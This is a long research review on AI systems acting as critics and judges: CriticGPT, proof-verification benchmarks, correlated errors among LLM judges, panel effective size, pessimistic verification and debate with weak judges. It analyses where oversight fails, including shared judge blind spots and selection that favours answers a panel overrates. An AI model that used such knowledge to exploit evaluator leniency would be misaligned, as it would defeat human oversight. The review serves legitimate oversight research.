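Most of the evidence on CriticGPT comes from a procedure its developers call tampering. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were told to check that a critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which reviewers had flagged during ordinary work. Raters saw a description of the known bug and gave each critique separate scores for the bugs it caught, the bugs it invented and whether it missed anything severe.

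Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to review code caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues don't treat this as a comparison with the best human reviewers. The contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the library the code used.

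The models also invented bugs and raised nitpicks far more often than people did. Training reduced the rate, but McAleese and colleagues describe it as "still quite high". In a typical example, CriticGPT's review of the "/safedir" function identified the real security hole but also included a claim that opening the file in read mode ignored other possible uses and might create vulnerabilities, although the task had not asked for any other use.

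A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real flaw, but also more likely to include a false one. If each comment had a 10% chance of being false, a critique with two comments would contain at least one false comment 19% of the time, and a critique with five comments 41% of the time. CriticGPT controls this trade-off with an adjustable bonus. For each program, it samples 28 critiques, adds the bonus to a critique's quality score for every passage it criticises, and picks the critique with the highest total. Raising the bonus across the tested range lengthened the average critique from two comments to five and increased both real and false complaints. Nobody knows which bonus is best for producing training data, since finding out would take a separate training run for each.

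Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft did better than the model alone at any of these settings. They caught about as many bugs and reported fewer invented ones, mainly by deleting comments from the draft, and they seldom added comments of their own.

CriticGPT also reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer checked "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT's reports therefore helped locate errors, but about three in four led to no substantial change in rating, as often happens when most of the work under review is good.

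### The plan-checking test again

The best-known early figure for false acceptances comes from a 2023 test by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, for a standard block-stacking puzzle called Blocksworld. When it rejected a plan, it tried again using its own feedback, up to 15 times. The test scored only its verdict on the final plan for each problem, which was usually a plan it had accepted, because acceptance ended the loop.

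This way of counting leaves out most of the critic's rejections. GPT-4 produced 3.48 plans per problem on average, so it judged about 348 plans and rejected the 248 or so that came before the final ones. If all of these earlier plans were invalid, the false acceptance rate over all plans was 38 of 293, or 13%. If all were valid, the rate was the published 84%. If 60% were invalid, as GPT-4's plans were when it had a single attempt, the rate was about 20%. The false objection rate is just as uncertain, because when GPT-4 rejected a valid plan, it produced another, and only the final plan was counted.

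The share of accepted plans that were invalid doesn't depend on these assumptions. GPT-4 accepted 92 plans, and 38 of them (41%) were invalid. A loop that stops at the first acceptance gives the critic several chances to accept an invalid plan, so even a critic with a modest false acceptance rate can approve many of them.

### Proofs with expert labels

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models available in July 2026 on 888 proofs written by language models. The problems came from university courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying examinations and a student contest. Experts read every proof to the end because the first error in a model's proof is often not the one that invalidates it. They separated fatal errors from those that a minor correction would fix.

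Each model had to say whether a proof was valid and why. Another model compared each critique with the experts' notes to check whether the critic had found the right error for the right reason. Human assessors agreed with this comparison in 96.7% of cases. The table gives the results for six of the eleven critics.

| Critic | Valid proofs it rejected | Wrong proofs it accepted | Wrong proofs it rejected for an adequate reason |
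|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 35% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 61% | 32% |

All eleven models had a higher false acceptance rate (43% on average) than false objection rate (15%). These proofs are harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues kept the ones on which a smaller model gave conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly. The rates therefore apply to plausible proofs and would be lower on a mixture that included obvious failures.

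Critics score lower when their reasons are graded as well as their verdicts. The average share of wrong proofs rejected (the true negative rate) falls by 12.3 points, from 57.5% to 45.2%, because more than a fifth of the correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. Kong and colleagues rate each critic by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs it accepts and the share of wrong proofs it rejects. GPT-5.5 reaches 76.0 on verdicts alone. With reasons included, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the best score at 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 64.9. Recent models therefore still seem better at recognising a flaw than at stating it, although some of the rejections with faulty reasons may have been lucky guesses.

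Models with similar overall scores can fail in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 have almost the same balanced F1 on verdicts (64.4 and 65.9), but Gemini accepts nearly everything that is valid and half of what is wrong, while GPT-5.2 rejects about a third of what is valid and accepts about a third of what is wrong. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 wrong ones. In 94 of the 95 false rejections it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 wrong ones.

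Skill at writing proofs carries over only partly to judging them. Structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for only 2% of GPT-5.5's failures when it wrote proofs, but they appeared in 22% of the wrong proofs it accepted. Kong and colleagues compared the two skills on 31 problems that the models had to both solve and judge. The better provers rejected more of the wrong proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78 across the eleven models) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49), so success as a prover correlated only weakly with overall quality as a critic (0.21).

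False acceptance is also the main problem in contest mathematics. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two human-labelled benchmarks, IMO-GradingBench (1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems) and Hard2Verify (200 problems from recent competitions, with solutions by strong models). Weak and strong critics accepted nearly the same share of the valid solutions but differed widely in how many flawed ones they caught. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the valid solutions, a false objection rate of about 8%, and its balanced F1 of 0.768 implies a false acceptance rate of about 34%.

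On code, CriticGPT erred in the opposite direction, towards false objections, and part of the difference may come from what the models were asked to do. CriticGPT was asked to list problems, and the models in *FinVerBench* that flagged nearly every clean financial statement were working through a checklist. The proof critics had to decide whether a whole argument was valid. Asking a model for problems seems to make false objections more likely, while asking for a verdict seems to make false acceptances more likely, but no experiment here varied the request while holding the work and the model fixed.

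### When the labels are wrong

As critics improve, mistakes in the labels make up a growing part of their measured error. Huang and colleagues read a sample of objections that models had raised to olympiad solutions with full marks, all of which counted as false objections under the labels. Of 20 objections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine identified a minor flaw and two were baseless. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had found a critical error in eight cases out of ten. Of 20 objections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, 18 were baseless.

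Huang and colleagues did this review themselves, and its result favours the method they propose, but they have published the cases for others to check. If they are right, the measured false objection rates of strong critics on this benchmark are too high by a factor of two or more, while those of weak critics are about right. So a test that can rank weak critics may fail on strong ones, whose errors matter most. Better labels would require graders more careful than the critic being tested. Huang and colleagues instead used GPT-5 to label a third benchmark, which they used only to test weaker models.

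### Critics that fail together

When one critic is unreliable, an obvious response is to ask several and count their votes. As with votes among proposers, the gain depends on how independent their errors are. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models that answer questions, or from models that grade answers and choose between them. Researchers usually call the grading models judges, but they do the work of critics, often without having to give reasons.

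*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. Some of the agreement may reflect mislabelled questions or one especially tempting wrong option, but these problems would affect a panel of critics too.

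A model that grades answers by comparing them with its own will accept a wrong answer when it has made the same error. Suppose a judge is also wrong on half of the questions that a proposer gets wrong. If it gave the same wrong answer as the proposer in 60% of those cases, it would accept 30% of all the proposer's wrong answers, compared with 17% if the two models chose among three wrong options at random. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider.

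*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had models grade written answers without a reference solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate on the written versions, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

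To find out whether this was more than favouritism within a family, Goel and colleagues defined a measure of similarity between any two models:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Goel and colleagues compute agreement from the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and chance agreement from each model's accuracy. A similarity of 0 means that two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Across nine judges and 39 graded models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This held for every judge after controlling for the graded model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

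### How many critics a panel is worth

A short formula converts correlated critics into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose n critics have equally variable errors, and the average correlation between the errors of two critics is r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single critic. A panel of m independent critics would have 1/m times the variance of one. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

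n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A panel's effective size falls from the full number of critics when the correlation r is 0 to one when r is 1. Nine critics with a correlation of 0.4 have an effective size of 9/4.2, or about two. Adding more critics of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports almost exactly this case. Its nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On 1,000 labelled items, all nine were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. If the nine also agreed on the wrong label each time, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. A shared bias towards the label "contradiction" was part of the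 cause. That label accounted for half of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong, although it was correct for only 16.5% of the items.

Varying the prompt adds little to a panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than writing a new prompt for a model already on the panel. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

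Using the strongest models from different providers may not make their errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses in pairs where the right choice was known. Ten judges built from small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Pairs of strong models from different providers shared about as many errors as pairs from the same provider. Strong and small models shared few errors with each other (a correlation of 0.07), and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

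The mixed panel's majority vote was nevertheless right slightly less often, on 91.5% of the pairs against 93.3% for the three strong models alone, because the small models added independent votes that were often wrong. Effective size measures how much the average error of a panel varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often the majority is right. It is more useful for warning against overconfidence in a panel's results. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two sets of responses, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

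*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked for independent errors by comparing ordinary language models with a different kind of model, Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

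On graded scales, the judges in this study agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noise in the labels, or a shared habit of marking more strictly than the human raters, could produce the same pattern. Part of the apparent correlation in any such study may come from wrong labels, which make several judges look mistaken at once, as Huang and colleagues found for proofs.

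### One objection is enough to reject

A majority vote works well when a critic is usually right, but on difficult proofs most of its runs may miss the flaw. If a critic notices a particular flaw in 30% of its runs, and the runs are independent, at least five out of nine runs will notice it only 10% of the time, but at least one will notice it 96% of the time. Pessimistic verification therefore runs the critic several times and rejects the proof if any run objects.

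The rule lowers false acceptances and raises false objections. If each run has a false acceptance rate α and a false objection rate β, n independent runs would have rates of αⁿ and 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ. With nine runs, a critic that wrongly objects to a valid proof 2% of the time would reject 17% of valid proofs. The rule therefore suits critics whose objections are rarely baseless. Huang and colleagues argue that current models meet this condition in mathematics, because they usually give a sound explanation before pointing to an error. They found that majority voting made almost no difference to a critic's performance, while pessimistic verification kept improving it as the number of runs increased.

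Their preferred version also changes what each run examines. The critic first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it examines each half closely, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds one. Three rounds take at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini on the 1,000 olympiad solutions, the false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%, and the measured false objection rate rose from 8% to 15%. The labels missed some errors, so the real increase in false objections was probably smaller.

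Kong and colleagues applied the plain version to a critic that they had trained on expert annotations. On just 94 held-out proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight runs accepted it lowered false acceptances from 23% to 15% and raised false objections from 19% to 21%. If the runs had been independent, false acceptances would have fallen to almost zero and false objections would have risen to about 81%. The changes were small because the critic mostly reaches the same verdict each time it reads the same proof. Repetition therefore adds few false objections but leaves most of the original false acceptances in place. Splitting the proof works better than repetition, perhaps partly because it gives the critic a different task on each run.

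### Errors that a panel cannot see

Disagreement within a panel is a useful sign that at least one critic is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a panel's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its critics share.

In their model, each judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, its quality may be 8 with no errors, or 5 with all three errors at +3. More generally, adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. The amount can differ from answer to answer, so true quality can't be determined from the scores alone, however many there are. Measuring disagreement doesn't help either, because the differences between judges also stay the same.

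Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the panel or an additional assumption about the errors. One stronger judge isn't enough, because its errors look exactly like errors the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality are enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. They suggest pairing an exact verifier with a judge from outside the panel, since two closely related language models would probably not have independent errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share.

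### Planted flaws and honest authors

Error rates from a labelled test carry over to other work only if the flaws in that work resemble those in the test. CriticGPT was trained on bugs planted by contractors, which were more severe than ChatGPT's natural mistakes and harder for people to find. The version of CriticGPT without the sampling procedure compared more favourably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, where it could be less thorough than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

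In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them. The critic had to find naturally occurring errors, and the solutions had taken far more computation to produce than the critiques. Proof benchmarks avoid planted errors, but selection affects their rates in a similar way, because proofs chosen for being hard to judge are no more typical of everyday work than planted bugs are.

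These tests also don't include anyone trying to get a wrong answer accepted. The flawed proofs in the mathematics benchmarks were attempts at correct proofs. The contractors who planted bugs came closer to acting as adversaries, since they could try each bug on a critic, but they only needed the critic to miss it once in three attempts. Someone with more to gain could keep trying until the critic missed the flaw every time.

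A system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel favours answers whose quality the panel overestimates, even if no answer was meant to deceive. Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors with roughly normal tails and no average bias, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most √(2 ln K) times the standard deviation of the panel's average error. For 100 answers, the limit is about three standard deviations. Averaging over more judges doesn't remove the part of the error that they share. The bound also covers an author who adapts each new answer to the scores of earlier ones, provided that the panel's errors on each new answer remain as small and as free of bias as before. That condition would fail if the author had learned where the panel is too generous.

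## Experiments with critics inside debates and revision loops

A test on labelled examples measures a critic on its own. In a debate or a revision loop, a judge or a proposer decides how to respond to the critic's verdict, and may ignore a correct objection or follow a false one. Experiments with whole systems therefore measure how accurately the judge labels answers, or how good the proposer's work is after revision.

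### Judged debate when nothing is hidden

Two studies from 2024 came to different conclusions about whether debate helps a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about long passages the judge could not read, and the judge did better with debate than with consultancy. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found small or no gains when the judge could see all the information. Elasky and colleagues, who discuss both studies, note that the advantage in reading tasks also weakens once the judge has the passage. Part of the gain in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

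In their own 2026 experiment, Elasky and colleagues had a proposer write an answer and a critic, a copy of the same model, declare whether it agreed and why. The two then exchanged two rounds of speeches. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, saw the full problem and the proposed answer, and labeled the answer right or wrong. In both debate and the consultancy baseline, the models argued only for positions they had chosen. Some earlier comparisons made consultants defend assigned answers, which could make consultancy look artificially weak.

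The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, whose solutions can be checked with hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The score is macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong answers. F1 for right answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the judge accepts. F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way from wrong answers and rejections. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that accepts every answer. If 61% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

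The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in points of macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues report the critics' errors as shares of all answers, and the last two columns show them converted into the two error rates.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Critic's false acceptance rate | Critic's false objection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 51% | 3% |
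| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 22% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 37% | 16% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat this lower figure as the more robust estimate. The two null results rule out only gains larger than about three to five points. The false acceptance rates on the puzzles are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 wrong answers.

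Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's false acceptance rate fell from about 61% under consultancy to 33% under debate, while its false objections hardly changed.

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. When the judge saw the answer alone, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived it again and then constructed a test that neither debater had run. Given three nodes and a requested total of 3, the program built a tree with a total of 5.

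### A critic better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to whether they meet two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of simply accepting it.

The error rates show why the first condition matters. The gpt-oss judge, seeing only the answer, accepted about 40% of wrong answers, while its critic accepted 53%, so following the critic would have led the judge to accept more of them. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge alone accepted 64% of wrong answers and the critic accepted 27%.

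Debate helped the Opus pair in a different way. The critic missed 51% of wrong answers, compared with about 41% for the judge alone, but it rejected only 3% of right answers, compared with about 35% for the judge alone. Many of the right answers the judge rejected were to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. For this pair, debate mostly prevented false objections compared with an unaided judge, but it prevented false acceptances compared with consultancy, which had raised the judge's false acceptance rate to about 70%.

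Every debater judged answers better than it produced them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing, so this advantage was a poor predictor of gains. The relevant comparison is between the critic and the judge.

To test this further, Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the 122B model used as the critic, and they varied the judge's prompt. The table shows macro-F1 on the programming problems.

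| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

Debate gave almost the same result in all four cases, and its gain over consultancy shrank because consultancy improved. The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The critic's accuracy seems to determine how well debate does, so a better judge gains less from the same critic. But when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, so that two independent proposers each defended an answer, the larger Qwen pair did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

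### Checking an objection or deferring to it

For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges did so in 78–100% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate, and the Qwen3-4B judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise the debaters' claims.

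In one gpt-oss debate, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic supplied this failing input as a witness in its last speech, although it wrongly stated that the program would print 0. The judge responded with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program contained no such special case, and the judge never traced the code on this input, but it accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

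The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the first. One model did all the classifying, no human checked its work, and the rates cover only verdicts that were correct. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the five pairs can't show whether the failure of just one would prevent a gain.

The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026) reports that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Recall here is the share of cases of a given kind that the judge identifies. The post concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Part of the drop must come from the questions, since those that mislead a strong critic are likely to be hard for the judge too. But if the judge reliably checked objections, its recall would fall less when the critic was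 wrong. In every pair that gained, the macro-F1 scores of the critic and the judge that heard it were within three points of each other, which fits either explanation.

### Rebuttals and faulty objections

Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. For the three pairs that gained from debate, judges who saw only the answer and this statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. Rebuttals did change 132 of the Qwen3-4B judge's 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance, but they did not make it more accurate overall.

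In the theory of debate, later rounds matter because they narrow a dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check. On these tasks, the critic can often point to such a step immediately, for example by naming an input on which the program fails. The two sides also spoke simultaneously in each round, so the critic did not choose a part of the argument for the proposer to expand. The result supports using a shorter procedure for short, checkable answers, but it provides little evidence about long arguments with a flaw that is hard to find.

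The critics accepted wrong answers mostly because they adopted the proposer's approach. On the puzzles, they checked a grid against the rule the proposer had inferred, without properly testing that rule against the examples. False objections on the programming problems usually contained a faulty simulation of the code. In one case, a critic left out a line that updated a counter and concluded that a correct program printed −1. When the proposer pointed out the missing update, the critic repeated the same simulation.

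Judges can invent flaws too. In another debate, both debaters correctly described a program as sound, but the judge claimed that it overwrote the last element of a list. The line just above the supposed error prevented this. The judge's original prompt required it to build its own counterexample, and cases like this led Elasky and colleagues to try the simpler prompt.

Wrong labels can make debate look harmful. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers labelled wrong when they saw a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks whose descriptions and tests disagree. In one task, the description implied a series of ten days but the test required nine, so a judge persuaded by a correct argument was marked wrong. Their automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140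 tasks.

### The later results on mathematics

The preprint left out mathematics because a final answer can be correct even when an essential step has no proof, so the label doesn't show whether the critic examined the reasoning. The forum post adds mathematics despite this problem, using about 740 competition problems graded on their final answers, and again reports macro-F1 scores.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first statement | Full debate |
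|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

With mathematics included, debate significantly beats consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. (The post calls the rest "the other two", but its figures show three.) Debate succeeds with the gpt-oss pair on mathematics but fails on code, so the conditions apply to a pair of models on a particular task.

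How much debate appears to help depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the answer alone as after a full debate. Its gain over consultancy came from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defence, which a system could also avoid by not letting the proposer speak. The larger Qwen pair improved by about five points over the answer alone. The three successes in the preprint are more convincing, with gains of about 15 to 19 points over the answer alone.

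A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards balanced verdicts. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts half at random scores 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and Nakasako replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, judges guessing at random with the real judges' acceptance rates would differ by about one point in macro-F1, while the real judges differed by 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for this pair and about 11 for each of the two pairs on puzzles.

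The same reader described the design as a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. That criticism is fair in terms of the theory. Under the instructions, the critic would lose by objecting to a right answer, and both sides could win by agreeing on one. Nobody trained the models to win, and no critic had a reason to mislead the judge. The results show that an honest second opinion can help a weaker model, but not whether the judge could resist a proposer or critic that had learned to exploit it.

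### Revision without a judge

In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied critique-passing at Meta, using the task of cleaning data tables. They call their system multi-agent debate, but it has no judge, and the proposer revises its output for up to three rounds.

In one task, the proposer had to write a workflow, which is a sequence of operations such as standardising dates or removing duplicate records. The main score was the share of operations that referred to columns present in the table. Criticism lowered this score for all four models.

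| Proposer and critic | Tasks | Proposer alone | After criticism | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 0.871 | 0.855 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 50 | 0.912 | 0.785 | −12.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0.796 | 0.667 | −12.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.645 | −15.5 |

None of these losses is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A later test with Claude on 84 tasks found a significant loss of 7.0 points. The score is also a narrow measure. The cleaned data was measured only for Claude, and its share of correct cells hardly changed (89.4% before criticism and 89.9% after). Criticism also made Claude's workflows more uneven, with perfect scores rising from 22 to 28 and complete failures from zero to two.

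Transcripts suggest how the damage happened. The critic's prompt told it to challenge every claim. It raised an average of 23.5 criticisms per task, and Claude agreed with 95% of them. Only 48% of the operations Claude added in response addressed a real problem in the data. Scores fell by 6.3 points on tasks that Claude had already handled almost perfectly and rose by 3.2 points on tasks where it had started badly.

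The critic's instructions strongly affected how much it objected. On the same tasks, a prompt that asked for factual checking produced 2.9 points per task, and a checklist produced 3.0. This supports the suspicion that asking a model for problems makes it report more of them. A checklist can still be harmful if it contains the wrong test. In a task that involved filling in missing values, the critic used a checklist to check whether the proposed value already existed in the table, which a missing value often does not. The critic rejected 66% of valid answers for this reason, and accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

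By contrast, criticism improved error detection. Parmar and colleagues asked Claude to list the faulty cells in 100 public data tables with planted errors. With criticism, its F1 score rose from 0.191 to 0.465. Precision, the share of listed cells that were faulty, rose from 0.279 to 0.685, and recall, the share of faulty cells that it listed, from 0.172 to 0.441. Removing false alarms cannot raise recall, so criticism must also have led Claude to errors it had missed. A majority vote over five independent attempts gave no improvement.

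The size of this gain depends heavily on the baseline. In a separate comparison of prompts, Claude alone scored 0.301 and the same kind of critic added 18.5 points. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained about 7 points each. Gemini's measured gain was 31 points, but 87 of its 100 initial outputs had scored zero because a program could not parse them. Once stricter instructions fixed the format, its gain shrank to 1.4 points.

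### When revision pays

Parmar and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple condition. Let p be the chance that the proposer's answer is right, c the chance that the critic judges it correctly, and f the chance that the proposer fixes an error the critic has caught. Suppose the proposer acts on every objection, and a right answer becomes wrong whenever the critic objects to it. There are then four cases, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the critic judges it correctly.

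| Proposer's answer | Critic | Probability | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | pc | Right |
| Right | Objects | p(1 − c) | Wrong |
| Wrong | Objects | (1 − p)c | Right with probability f |
| Wrong | Accepts | (1 − p)(1 − c) | Wrong |

Accuracy after revision is pc + (1 − p)cf. It exceeds p, the accuracy before revision, when

(1 − p)cf > p(1 − c).

The left side is the share of all answers that change from wrong to right after the critique, and the right side is the share that change from right to wrong. For a critic with c = 0.75 and a proposer with f = 0.9, the two sides are equal when the proposer's starting accuracy is 73%. If the proposer starts at 80%, 13.5% of the answers become right and 20% become wrong, so accuracy falls to 73.5%. If it starts at 50%, about 34% become right and 12.5% become wrong, so accuracy rises to about 71%. The same critic can therefore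 become harmful when developers pair it with a better proposer.

With separate false acceptance and false objection rates α and β, the condition becomes

(1 − p)(1 − α)f > pβ.

A lenient critic with a false acceptance rate of 45% and a false objection rate of 5% would be right 75% of the time on an even mix of right and wrong answers. So would a strict critic with these rates reversed. With the proposer that is right 80% of the time, the lenient critic would raise accuracy to 86%, while the strict one would lower it to 61%. On the ARC puzzles, the Opus critic resembled the lenient one, missing half of the wrong answers but objecting to only 3% of the right ones. Such a critic would be a poor safeguard against wrong answers but might still be useful for revision.

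Parmar and colleagues report that their condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect in all their tasks and produces no false positives across 19 published comparisons. This is weak confirmation because they mostly rated the critic's accuracy as "high" or "low" from the nature of the task and gave f a rough value such as 0.2 or 0.5. For error detection, they estimated the critic's accuracy from the precision after criticism, which is part of the result the condition should predict.

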